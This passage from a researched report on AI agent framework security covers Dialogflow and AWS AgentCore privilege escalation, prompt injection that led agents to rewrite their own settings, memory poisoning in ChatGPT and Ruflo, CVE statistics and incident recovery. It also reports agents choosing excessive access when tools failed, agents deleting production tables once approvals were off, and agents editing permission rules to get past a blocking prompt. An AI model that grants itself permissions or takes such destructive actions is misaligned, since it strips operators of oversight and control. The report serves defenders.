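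These percentages are not estimates of how often deployed agents misuse access. In the simulation, every weaker tool failed on its first call and no stronger tool ever failed, which is unlikely in a real company. Real agents may have dozens of tools that only partly overlap. A real failure may also be permanent, which could make asking for more access reasonable.

The tools returned prepared text and changed nothing, so the study cannot show how often choosing broader access would have caused damage. A deployed framework might also have asked the user to approve that choice. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, and results varied so much between models that it is risky to apply one model's rate to another. The study does show that an agent can choose excessive access without an attacker, and that an unreliable service makes this more likely.

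### One edit permission in Google's Dialogflow

The people who configure an agent can also have too much authority. Companies use Dialogflow CX, a Google cloud platform, to build customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes how someone with permission to edit one Dialogflow CX agent could take control of others.

A Dialogflow agent follows playbooks, which set out the steps of a conversation and can include Python code. Anyone with the permission `dialogflow.playbooks.update` could add Python code to a playbook. An administrator could restrict this permission to a single agent, so it seemed to allow only edits to one chatbot's script.

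All agents that used this feature in the same Google Cloud project ran their code in one shared environment, which Google managed and customers could not inspect or control. Varonis found that code from one agent could alter the environment and so affect the other agents that used it. An attacker could then read those agents' conversations with users and make them send false messages, such as a request to log in again. Google's logs did not record the change to the environment.

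The researchers found that code in the shared environment could send data to the internet even if the customer had set up Google's controls to keep data inside a protected perimeter. The code could also obtain access tokens for an account belonging to Google. That account had few privileges, but Varonis argues that customers' code should not have been able to reach its tokens.

Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google released an initial fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June, before Varonis published its findings on July 7. Varonis knew of no attacks before the fix. Google and Varonis recommend that customers review past playbook changes for anything suspicious.

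Varonis writes that an attacker could control every agent in the project, but according to its technical account, only agents with embedded code share the environment. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) more carefully reports that an attacker could "in some cases" interfere with other chatbots. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attack did not involve deceiving the model, so a model more resistant to deception would not have prevented it.

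Earlier flaws in Dialogflow let people who could edit an agent exceed their own permissions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes a flaw that let someone who could edit an agent's webhooks (its connections to other services) gain permissions across the project. Google fixed it in February 2025. Tenable (2025) found that some Dialogflow tools ran under the platform's own identity, which had broad permissions across Google Cloud. Someone who could edit an agent's tools could therefore start cloud programs that their own account did not have permission to start.

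An administrator deciding who may edit an agent has to consider which identity the agent's code and tools run under. Otherwise, a small editing permission can give someone access that the administrator would have refused to grant directly.

### An agent's credentials on Amazon's cloud

*AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, by the access-management software company BeyondTrust, examines a similar problem in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and running agents. It covers four AgentCore services, which run agents, execute code or operate a web browser. Each runs in a small virtual machine that isolates it from other work.

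A customer can give the machine an execution role, which is a set of permissions for using other AWS services. AgentCore then gives the machine temporary credentials for that role. The agent may need them to read stored files, for example, but any other code in the machine can read the credentials too. AWS has long done the same for ordinary virtual servers.

BeyondTrust found that one AWS permission, `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, was enough to obtain the credentials of an existing agent that used AWS's own login system. The permission lets its holder run commands inside the agent's machine with full administrative rights. These commands bypass the agent, so the model never processes them and its safety controls do not apply. Someone with few permissions could gain all the permissions of the agent's role.

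AWS's ready-made policy for full AgentCore access includes this permission, as does any policy that grants all AgentCore actions. AWS advises customers to grant it only to those who need to run commands directly. This route uses a documented feature, and BeyondTrust does not mention a patch for it, so customers have to limit the permission themselves.

Customers can also limit or omit the role. The code-execution and browser services work without one, so customers whose tasks don't need AWS access can omit it, leaving no credentials to steal. The two services that run agents require a role, and BeyondTrust recommends giving it only the permissions the agent uses. Anyone who stole its credentials could then do only what the agent was meant to do.

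Customers may not have chosen the role's permissions carefully. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically creates a role when it deploys an agent. According to BeyondTrust, customers often add permissions to the default roles for other work, and a thief would gain those permissions too.

The theft can also be hard to notice because, by default, AWS's main audit log records the creation of these services but not the calls that run code in them. Customers have to turn on additional logging to record those calls, and even then the logs don't show what happened inside a browser service session.

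### Reaching the same credentials through a package name

The command permission matters mainly when someone already has some access to a company's AWS account. Sergio Garcia, a researcher at BeyondTrust, also found two flaws that could expose an agent's credentials to an outsider. Both were in the AgentCore Python SDK function that installs software packages in the code-execution service. The function did not ensure that a package name was treated only as data, so a crafted name could run as a command.

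AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the original flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden input, as in several cases in the previous section. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that AWS released version 1.6.1 in April with a stricter check, which Garcia also bypassed. AWS fixed this bypass, CVE-2026-16796, in version 1.18.1 in July. The function now marks each name as plain text for the shell and accepts fewer name formats.

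*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an attack could expose credentials only if the application used a vulnerable SDK version, passed input that an attacker could influence to the installation function, and ran the code in a service with a role attached. The input could come from a user, a document the agent had read, or a list of required packages in an untrusted repository. The virtual machine's isolation held, but it did not protect the credentials because they were already inside the machine.

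In its security bulletins, AWS describes the original flaw as a way to redirect package downloads to an outsider's server or read files in the sandbox, and CVE-2026-16796 as a way to run commands there. AWS does not mention the role's credentials in either bulletin. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advised customers who could not upgrade against passing untrusted or model-generated package names to the function. AWS rated both flaws 7.3 under CVSS 3.1. That score is the same whether a service has no role or one that can read every customer's files, although the possible losses are very different.

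In another case, the tool list did limit the damage. AWS (2026) fixed a flaw in AgentCore's managed agent harness on July 31 by rejecting requests with caller-supplied tool calls. AWS said that an attacker could have used only the tools the customer had configured. A short tool list therefore limits attacks that must go through the framework's tools, but it gives little protection once an attacker can run code alongside the agent.

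In October, Zenity, which sells security software for agents, disclosed more AgentCore flaws when it announced an attack it called AgentCorruption. Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, reports that one malicious prompt could lead to stolen credentials and control of other agents in the same AWS account and region. As in Dialogflow, an attacker who compromised one agent could reach others unrelated to its task.

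### When an agent can edit its own settings

Permission rules protect a user only if the agent cannot rewrite them. Many frameworks keep these rules in ordinary files, and coding agents spend much of their time editing files. If an agent can write to its own settings file, it can add a rule that allows a command that previously needed the user's approval. The framework will then apply the new rule as if the user had written it.

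An agent's effective authority therefore includes everything it could permit itself to do by changing the settings within its reach. If it can change all its permission rules, the only remaining limits are those enforced by something else, such as the operating system or an online service. An agent might edit a rule without malice, because a permission prompt was blocking its task or because a document it had read contained an instruction to do so.

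Researchers found that injected text could lead the coding agent Amp to change its own settings and then run an attacker's commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this among 11 attacks on real agents and classifies it partly as a failure of tamper resistance, the principle that attackers must not be able to alter the parts of a system that enforce its security.

Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a related flaw, CVE-2026-30615, one of the OX Security findings described earlier. The agent could edit the file that defines its local tool servers, so an attacker whose text led the agent to change that file could run a program on the developer's machine.

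An agent's saved notes can also cause lasting harm, even though they grant no permissions. The position paper describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac application in which text from an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. A framework can't simply lock memory, which must stay writable to be useful, but it can treat saved notes as untrusted text and prevent them from changing what the agent may do.

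Security settings rarely need to change during a task, so the framework can keep them where the agent cannot write. These settings include permission rules, tool-server definitions, hooks, sandbox settings and any environment values that affect which programs run. Blocking only the agent's file-editing tool is not enough, because a shell command or test script could still change the same file. The operating system can block all these routes if the settings belong to a different account from the one that runs the agent's commands.

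A person should approve each change to an agent's settings outside the agent, for example in a separate settings program or an administrator's console, before the framework applies it. If approval happens inside the agent's session, the user may see only the agent's explanation of the change and may be eager to continue the task. An agent that can control the screen might also be able to click the approval button itself. The agent can still draft and explain a change, as long as the approval program shows the exact new setting.

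Claude Code's protection of its settings folder only partly meets this standard, because in auto mode the classifier can approve an edit without a person seeing it.

Separating the settings from the agent also makes some convenient features harder to build, such as letting a user approve a command permanently, which requires the framework to save a new rule. If the framework and the agent's commands run under the same account, the operating system cannot distinguish the user's choice from an edit by the agent. The framework would need to run those commands under a more restricted account or in a sandbox that cannot write to the settings.

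## How these flaws differ from ordinary application vulnerabilities

Most of the programming mistakes in the previous sections are older than AI agents. Developers already knew that a program should not run an outsider's text as code, accept a file path without checking where it leads, or leave a control interface without a login. Code editors also ran commands from project files before agents did. One could argue from this that agent frameworks need the same care as other software and no separate theory.

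Microsoft compares the Semantic Kernel flaws with database injection in early web applications. A website might build a command in the database language SQL from its own text and whatever a visitor typed into a search box. A visitor who typed SQL could change what the command did. Agents do something similar when they pass text from a conversation to a tool that runs programs or opens files. Microsoft says the model works as designed when it turns a request into a tool call, and blames the frameworks and tools that trust the result.

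### Evidence that the mistakes are familiar

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj et al., 2026) examines 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related software. It compares the weaknesses the advisories list from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. Code injection was the most common, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. The study found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models, partly because people who write advisories choose from a catalogue that mostly predates agents.

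Ordinary bugs show a similar pattern. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) classified 409 fixed bugs from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. General programming mistakes caused 52% of them. Another 22% had causes specific to agents, and more than half of those were incompatibilities between a framework and a model.

These bugs were mostly crashes and wrong results, not security flaws. But in 14 cases the framework silently ignored a setting the user had chosen. If it ignored a setting that restricted a tool, the user would rely on a protection that was not active.

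People who consider agents a new problem point to four differences: settings act as programs, the model turns untrusted text into privileged requests, each layer is built as if another had already done the checks, and harm can occur even when every component works as designed.

### Settings that act as programs

Settings in agent frameworks act as programs, as do build files, editor tasks and spreadsheet macros. Agent frameworks differ in that the model itself can also write the settings, as the Amp and Windsurf cases showed.

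OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes another such case. OpenClaw had a tool that let the model change the configuration of the gateway, the central service that connects users, agents and machines. Developers maintained by hand a list of settings the model must not change, but they added new settings without updating it. As a result, a manipulated model with access to the tool could make lasting changes to how OpenClaw ran commands, connected to networks and forwarded credentials.

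An incomplete denylist caused the flaw, as in several earlier cases. The manipulated model was new, and this difference depends largely on the model's ability to turn text into requests.

### Untrusted text and privileged requests

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never treats that text as part of the command, whatever it contains.

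A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text in its input. If a company asks a model to assess job applications, an applicant can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give such sentences less weight, but these methods only make the attack less likely to work. David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

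The two comparisons concern different parts of the system. Microsoft could fix the hotel search where the city name ran as code, much as web developers fixed their database queries. That fix works whatever the model does, but it doesn't help in a case like the confidential report emailed to a stranger, where the request itself is valid.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often published flaws depend on a model. The team collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five researchers reviewed the records. Only 41 of the vulnerabilities (1.4%) required a model's involvement to exploit. The others were ordinary weaknesses that an attacker could exploit directly, for example by supplying a malicious file that ran code when the software loaded it.

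Of those 41 flaws, 51.2% were critical. In 27 of them, the application ran code or a database query that the model had written. In seven, the model chose a tool or its parameters for a privileged action. In the other seven, the application displayed or processed the model's output unsafely. Most of the flaws that depended on a model were therefore familiar injection flaws, which developers can often fix in the code that receives the model's output.

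The count of 41 probably understates the problem, because it excludes unclear cases and flaws that no one recorded. If an agent follows a hidden instruction using tools that all work correctly, the flaw may never appear in a vulnerability database. Still, this is the best supported of the four proposed differences, since there is no known equivalent of the parameterized query for a model's decisions.

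### Checks left to another layer

The evidence for gaps between layers comes mainly from OpenClaw. It has separate adapters for 15 messaging services, and an owner can list the people whose messages the agent should accept. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories in which an adapter compared this list with a sender's display name or username, which the sender could change. Each adapter's developer had decided independently how to identify people, and no shared code checked those decisions. The fix in two cases the researchers examined closely was to accept only the permanent account identifier assigned by the messaging service.

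Other flaws crossed several layers. One part of OpenClaw treated anyone authorized to run commands as also authorized to change the rules for approving them. Other parts treated the values they received as coming from a trusted source. Suwansathit and colleagues write that each assumption was reasonable on its own. The flaws were rated moderate or high in separate advisories, but together they could let an outsider run code on the host.

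Services in large web applications can also trust one another too much, so the mistake is not unique to agents. The model makes it harder to detect because the last layer receives an ordinary tool call with no record of whose text led to it. OpenClaw stored messages between agents as if the user had typed them, so the receiving model could not distinguish them from the user's own messages. Its developers fixed this by labeling each message with its origin.

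Shifat and colleagues found similar combinations when they classified 100 of their advisories by the ten main risks that OWASP, a software security foundation, lists for language-model applications. Supply-chain risk applied to 44 advisories, excessive autonomy or permissions to 20, and prompt injection to 18. More than one risk applied to 37. A typical combination was a manipulated prompt, a missing check on the model's output and a tool that could run commands.

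### What the OpenClaw advisories count

Suwansathit and colleagues classified the 470 OpenClaw advisories they had collected by April 2026 according to the part of the system where the vulnerable operation occurred, and related each part to the stages of an attack. Five stages came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods: initial access, execution, credential theft, privilege escalation and final impact. They added a sixth, context manipulation, in which an attacker changes what the model reads so that it requests harmful actions.

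| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes requests between parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | Receive messages from outside services and check the sender | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out the model's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Confines tools in a sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
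| Plugins and skills | Add abilities from other authors | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | Connect to the operating system, the model's provider and other agents | 6 | 1.3% |

These figures seem to support the view that little is new. Just over half of the advisories concern the gateway and message channels, which both involve old problems such as checking a login or a sender's identity. Only 11 concern the text the model reads.

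The table records where each flaw was, not how an attacker reached it, so the 2.3% is not the share of attacks that involve the model. A flaw in the command policy is counted under the command policy even if an attacker first has to manipulate the model into requesting the command. The command policy and tool dispatch, which both handle actions that a model may have chosen, together account for 31% of the advisories.

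OpenClaw's rules for accepting reports may also keep that share low. Its *Security trust model* says the project usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also bypasses a permission rule, a login or the sandbox. It also says that in most failures, someone messages the agent and the agent does what they asked. If so, the most common failures produce no advisory.

Other projects sometimes differ in what they count as a vulnerability. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, lists CVE-2026-81834 for MetaGPT, a framework for teams of agents. MetaGPT could follow malicious instructions hidden in a project's introductory file. A difference in the number of such flaws reported for two frameworks may therefore reflect their reporting rules more than their security.

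The shares also depend on where researchers looked. Between the February and April counts, advisories about the command policy rose from 46 to 77, but their share fell from 24.2% to 16.4% because researchers were finding more flaws elsewhere. Advisories about plugins and skills, for example, rose from 7 to 28. A repeated mistake can also add a dozen entries, as happened with display names, even if it is much less dangerous than a flaw with only one entry.

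OpenClaw was also unusual in gaining more than 200,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, within weeks of its January relaunch, before it had a mature process for handling security reports. A framework with fewer advisories may be safer, or fewer people may have examined it. The study is good evidence about the kinds of mistakes in one large framework, but its percentages should not be applied to other frameworks.

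### A vulnerability with no CVE

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) argues that the CVE system, which records flaws in products, misses a lasting gap between an agent's mandate (what it is supposed to do) and its effective authority (what it is able to do). This gap can exist even when every component behaves as documented.

They call such a gap an "agentic posture vulnerability" and define it by four conditions:

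- The combination of settings and access persists beyond a single event.
- It applies to a kind of task that people approve or routinely expect.
- The agent can cause a consequential effect.
- That effect exceeds the mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for the organization to govern the agent's authority.

The main example comes from an unnamed company. Three developers had turned off approval prompts for their AI agents because the interruptions slowed their work. Their machines also held credentials that gave access to the production database. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems.

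The company found that both tables were temporary and that the developers had recently created them and planned to rebuild them. The deletions were authorized and no production data was lost, so the company did not treat them as security incidents. But no control distinguished a temporary table from an important one, and a different task could have led an agent to delete customer records. This gap did not come from a faulty software version that the company could upgrade.

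Salomon and colleagues cite CVE-2025-55284 as an ordinary product defect. Claude Code's default list of permitted actions was too broad and allowed unauthorized file access and network transfers. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4.

Security teams managed excessive permissions and unsafe settings long before agents existed, and Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found a new root cause. Their argument is about how to track the problem. With the same access, an agent might change a database in one session and send a credential elsewhere in the next. A team that writes an alert for the first command may miss the second, and the agent still has the access that allowed both.

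One proposal is to keep a single lasting record for the underlying access, with an owner, a list of affected agents and evidence of any harmful or risky actions. The record stays open until someone reduces the access, adds an effective check or formally accepts the risk for a limited period. In the database example, the team would have to test every affected agent and confirm that it could no longer change production tables without separate approval.

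The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, which develops security products for coding agents, and they cannot release the records behind their example. They list ways to test whether their method leads to faster repairs and fewer repeat problems, but have not yet run those tests. The mandate can also be hard to establish. A request to "clean up the test data" may not make clear which tables an agent is allowed to delete, and they recommend human review when the evidence is unclear.

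### How far an ordinary flaw reaches into an agent

An ordinary flaw can also have wider effects when it is in software an agent uses. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the effects of known flaws in open-source software stayed in the underlying program or reached the model.

They first examined 52 cases from 49 open-source projects, set up conditions that would trigger each flaw, and observed a security effect in 51. In four of these, the effect stayed in the runtime, for example as a changed file, and did not appear in the tool's result. In 15, it entered the tool's result but did not reach the model, because the framework removed the relevant text or lost it when converting the result to another format. In the remaining 32, or 63% of the 51, the effect appeared in the model's input.

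The researchers then built OSCAR, which automates this analysis. It uses a flaw's public description and patch to determine what triggers the flaw and which behavior the patch should stop. It then runs the same task with the vulnerable and repaired versions, keeping everything else the same, and looks for differences that match the patch. Finally, it traces the effects of those differences through the tool's result to the model's input.

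On a separate set of 50 cases, OSCAR correctly identified 27 of the 28 that had a security effect and 21 of the 22 that did not. It also found the furthest point the effect reached in 24 of those 28 cases.

Ji and colleagues applied OSCAR to five agent frameworks running inside ARIS, an open-source system for automated research. They scanned the outside packages that the frameworks depend on and found 303 CVEs. They also identified 25 instances of vulnerable code that the agents could reach through normal use. OSCAR found a security effect in nine of these instances, and manual inspection confirmed all nine. Four effects stayed in the runtime, and five reached the model.

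In one of the five, the agent used a vulnerable version of Requests, a popular Python package for contacting websites. Requests selected a stored credential it should not have used, and the credential appeared in the tool's result. The framework, OpenCode, saved the result in the session's history and included it in the next request to the model. An investigator would have to check the session history and the model request as well as the website that received the credential.

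In another case, a tool for controlling mobile devices saved a screenshot outside the permitted folder. The tool's result did not show this, so a person or a second model reviewing the agent's conversation would not have noticed it. Monitoring the conversation can reveal some effects of ordinary flaws, but investigators also need records from the operating system.

The nine effects came from five CVEs, because several frameworks used the same vulnerable packages. The researchers designed the tasks and conditions to trigger the flaws, so nine out of 25 is not an estimate of how often such effects occur in real use. A case without an effect may still be dangerous with different input.

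### What scanners and severity scores leave out

The ARIS test shows that a scanner can find 303 CVEs in an agent's packages without identifying which ones affect the agent's work. Checking whether the agent can reach the vulnerable code narrows the list but still produces false alarms. In the 50-case test, this check flagged all 28 cases with a security effect, but also 16 of the 22 without one.

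Newer scanners look for problems specific to agents. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which analyzes MCP tools individually and in combination. The researchers collected 10,121 servers, tested a sample of 150 of the scanner's reports, and confirmed 124 of them (83%). This rate helps a team decide whether to investigate an alert, but it does not measure how many flaws the scanner missed.

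Asking a language model to review the code may not be enough to find these flaws. *AgentLens* reports a test on 20 known OpenClaw vulnerabilities in which a model working alone found none in one run and two in each of two other runs. The same model found more when it followed the AgentLens auditing process.

Even a perfect code scanner would have missed the database problem at the unnamed company, because a combination of settings and credentials on the developers' machines caused it. According to Salomon and colleagues, companies often have the necessary information, but it is spread across separate systems that track commands, permissions, credentials and database queries. Someone has to combine these records and compare them with the agent's task.

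As with the AgentCore flaws, a published CVSS base score is the same whatever credentials a company has given its agent. The standard does let organizations adjust the score for their own systems. Shifat and colleagues also found that GitHub advisories have no field for whether an attack involves a model, so a team cannot easily search for those cases.

A gap with no CVE usually has no published severity score, and a team cannot rate it from one setting alone. Turning off approval prompts may be reasonable on a disposable test machine but dangerous on one that can reach customer data. Salomon and colleagues suggest considering the possible damage, the systems the agent can reach, its autonomy and how long the exposure lasts, but they do not offer a tested formula. Until one exists, a written description of the worst action the agent could take is more useful than an invented number.

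When a flaw has a CVE, the product's maker is normally responsible for fixing it and users are responsible for installing the fix. Responsibility for a gap between systems is less clear. In the database example, one team might manage the agents, another the developers' accounts and a third the database. Each team could consider its own settings acceptable unless one person were responsible for how they combine.

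Makers also influence these combinations through default settings. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking for approval, which the project describes as intentional for a single trusted operator. Its documentation tells people who do not trust one another to use separate gateways. This explains why the project would reject a report about the default, but, as in the STDIO dispute, intentional behavior can still be unsafe in some settings. The maker can change a risky default for everyone, but only the organization using the agent can decide which credentials the agent can reach.

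The organization also has to decide how much risk from the model itself it can accept. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection.

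## Patching and recovery after a flaw is published

After a flaw in an agent framework is published, an organization that uses the framework has to find the affected copies, update them, check that the fixed version is running and look for signs of an earlier attack. Attackers may start exploiting the flaw within a day, which leaves little time to work out what is installed.

### Finding the affected copies

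In *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface*, an article for the security-testing company Synack, Mote recommends an inventory of models, agents, MCP servers, tools, plugins, credentials, data stores and memory. It includes software that individual developers installed without central approval. Each entry should also record the version and where the copy came from. The AutoJack flaw, for example, was in two test releases of AutoGen Studio but not in the stable one.

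One product may contain another under a different name. In June 2026, an advisory from GitLab (2026) described a flaw in agentic-flow, whose MCP server placed tool parameters directly into system commands. The developers had fixed the same mistake elsewhere in the project but missed the MCP server's files. The advisory also links to a release of Ruflo, an open-source platform for coordinating groups of agents, which suggests Ruflo's users needed an update too.

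The next step is to match the inventory to published advisories. Teams need to follow each project's own advisories and release notes as well as the CVE catalogue, which can omit flaws or list them late. Anthropic's hook flaw had only a GitHub advisory, and Cursor's early flaw had no advisory. Ruflo's maintainer published an advisory for a more serious flaw, CVE-2026-59726, on July 1, according to *RufRoot* (Callahan, 2026). The official CVE record, MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), followed on July 9.

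### Attacks on Langflow within 20 hours

Langflow, an agent-building tool, lets people publish a flow (a sequence of steps) that visitors can run without logging in. The server should have run only the stored flow, but a flaw, CVE-2026-33017, let visitors submit their own flow to run instead. Flows can contain Python code, which the server ran without a sandbox, so an outsider could take control of the server without an account.

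GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), a copy of the advisory, distinguishes this flaw from an older Langflow flaw that the developers fixed by requiring a login. Requiring a login here would have broken public flows.

According to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), the Langflow advisory appeared on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC. The security company Sysdig was running honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that Sysdig saw the first attack attempt within 20 hours of disclosure and the first successful data theft just under 25 hours after it. The honeypots show that attackers were searching for vulnerable servers, but not how many real servers they broke into.

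CISA maintains a catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of attacks. NIST's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) shows that CISA added the Langflow flaw on March 25 and gave US federal civilian agencies until April 8, 22 days after disclosure, to deal with it. The catalogue helps a team decide which of many flaws to fix first, but an organization that waited for this listing would have started responding a week after the first attacks.

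### A release that did not contain the fix

Installing the latest release in that first week would not have helped. *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* (Engelberg and Ouzan, 2026) reported on March 26 that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable, although its release notes mentioned a fix and both the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's database treated it as safe. The maintainers' advisory named 1.9.0 as the first fixed version, but they had not yet released it.

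The two researchers, from the software company JFrog, looked through the changes in 1.8.2 and could not find the fix. They then ran a public attack against their own copies, one from the Python package registry and one from the official container image, and it worked on both. Users had asked for that container image the day before because they believed it was safe. The maintainers confirmed the finding and quickly corrected the list of affected versions. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-33017*, also lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version.

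Engelberg and Ouzan confirmed that the attack failed on one of Langflow's nightly builds, which are automatically produced development versions, and recommended switching to a nightly build until 1.9.0 came out. CISA told agencies to stop using the product if no mitigation was available. Disconnecting a server that was open to the internet was probably safer than running a nightly build, because a development version may have other faults.

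When sources disagree about which version fixes a flaw, a team should assume the later one until someone has tested the earlier one. The team also has to check which version is running, because updating a program's files does not change a copy already in memory. GajShield's *Ruflo MCP flaw lets unauthenticated attackers run commands and poison AI memory* advises confirming that containers have restarted after an update.

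A fixed version may not stay safe for long. CISA added an older Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in May, as The Hacker News' *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reported, and another in July. In August it added CVE-2026-9198, which affects every version from 1.0.0 through 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026). A team that had upgraded to 1.9.0 in the spring was therefore vulnerable again.

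### Time to fix and time exposed

Vendors are often judged by how quickly they fix a reported flaw. Check Point's dates for the three Claude Code flaws give these intervals:

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days |
| :- | :- | :- | -: |
| Project hooks that ran without separate approval | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 36 |
| Tool servers that started before the trust prompt (CVE-2025-59536) | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 19 |
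| Exposed API key (CVE-2026-21852) | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | 61 |

These figures measure Anthropic's response, but how long a user was exposed depends on when that user installed and replaced the vulnerable version. Suppose a developer installed a version with the hook flaw on July 10, 2025, and updated on October 10. The developer was exposed for 92 days: 11 before Check Point's report, 36 while Anthropic worked on the fix, and 45 after the fix was available. Anthropic could have shortened only the 36-day period by working faster.

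The danger also rises within the window once a flaw is published, because attackers can then read about it instead of having to discover it themselves. Claude Code users who updated promptly had the fix before Check Point publicly explained the flaw. Langflow users had no fixed stable release to install for at least nine days after their flaw was explained publicly.

### Searching the exposure window

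An update prevents later attacks through the same flaw but does not show whether an earlier attack succeeded. For the Semantic Kernel search flaw, Microsoft tells each team to search the host's records from the time it deployed a vulnerable version until it installed 1.39.4 or later. The signs to look for are unexpected programs started by the agent's process, unusual outbound connections, and changes that would let an attacker return.

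Microsoft published ready-made searches for its own security software that cover the previous 30 days. GitHub's advisory for the flaw dates from February, but Microsoft's article dates from May. A team that upgraded in February and ran the searches unchanged in May would have checked only days after it had upgraded. The searches also mainly match agents that have "Semantic Kernel" in their command or folder name, so teams may need to add their own agents' names.

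Finding no sign of an attack in the logs is reassuring only if the logs would have recorded one. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, because the specification leaves detailed audit requirements to implementers. It recommends logs that let an investigator follow a sequence of actions across sessions and see where each request came from. An attacker who controls the host may also delete local records, so a copy of the logs on another machine is much more reliable. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* lists clearing the command history among the things an attacker could do.

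### Altered memory in Ruflo

An attack through CVE-2026-59726, a Ruflo flaw that Noma Security discovered and named RufRoot, could outlast the update. Ruflo's MCP bridge passes calls to 233 tools, one of which runs system commands. In the default container setup, the bridge accepted calls from the network without a login, though whether outsiders could reach it depended on the organization's firewall and other network controls. Anyone who reached it could run commands in the container, read stored conversations and the API keys for model providers, and change AgentDB, the store of learned patterns that Ruflo uses in later work.

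Noma reported the flaw on June 30, 2026, and SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) says that Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours. By default, version 3.16.3 makes the bridge available only on the same machine and turns off the command tool. It requires a login for the database, and for the bridge if an operator opens it to the network. A team that maintains its own copy of the old setup file should compare it with the new one, since the old file contained the unsafe network settings.

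The update does not change the contents of AgentDB. In a test, Noma planted a false company policy there that affected the deployment scripts Ruflo wrote afterwards. The entry would have survived an upgrade and kept affecting every user of that installation. Ruflo's guidance, which Mote quotes, warns that "a patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning."

Such entries are difficult to find. Mote points out that a malicious instruction may have been summarized, copied or merged into another entry, and that a team may never be able to prove it has found them all. Restoring an older copy avoids this problem only if the copy predates the exposure window. An installation that was open to the network from its first day has no such copy, so its owner has to review the whole store or start with an empty one. Mote prefers a clean rebuild when in doubt, but argues that agent memory needs version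 histories and a way to undo changes so that rebuilding does not become routine.

Noma demonstrated all this, including the altered memory, on its own installation of Ruflo. CISA had no evidence of attacks when MITRE published the record. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), a page from a vulnerability-tracking service, still showed none on November 21, although a working attack was public by then.

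Credential theft is better documented. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who broke into exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways, to collect credentials, set up continued access and mine cryptocurrency. Updating the gateway does not disable a stolen key, which the attacker can use from their own computer until its owner revokes it or it expires.

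### The order of recovery

Microsoft recommends treating the host as compromised if a search of the exposure window finds suspicious activity. Noma's stricter advice, quoted by Callahan, is that organizations exposed to a flaw like Ruflo's should assume their model-provider keys are already compromised. The difference makes sense because an attacker needed only one request to an open Ruflo bridge, while an attack on Semantic Kernel depended on more conditions. Noma's rule is better where an outsider could reach the vulnerable service directly and the logs are poor.

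Combined with what the earlier attacks left behind, the two companies' advice leads to this sequence:

1. Disconnect the affected system from the network, and save its logs and a copy of the agent's memory before changing anything.
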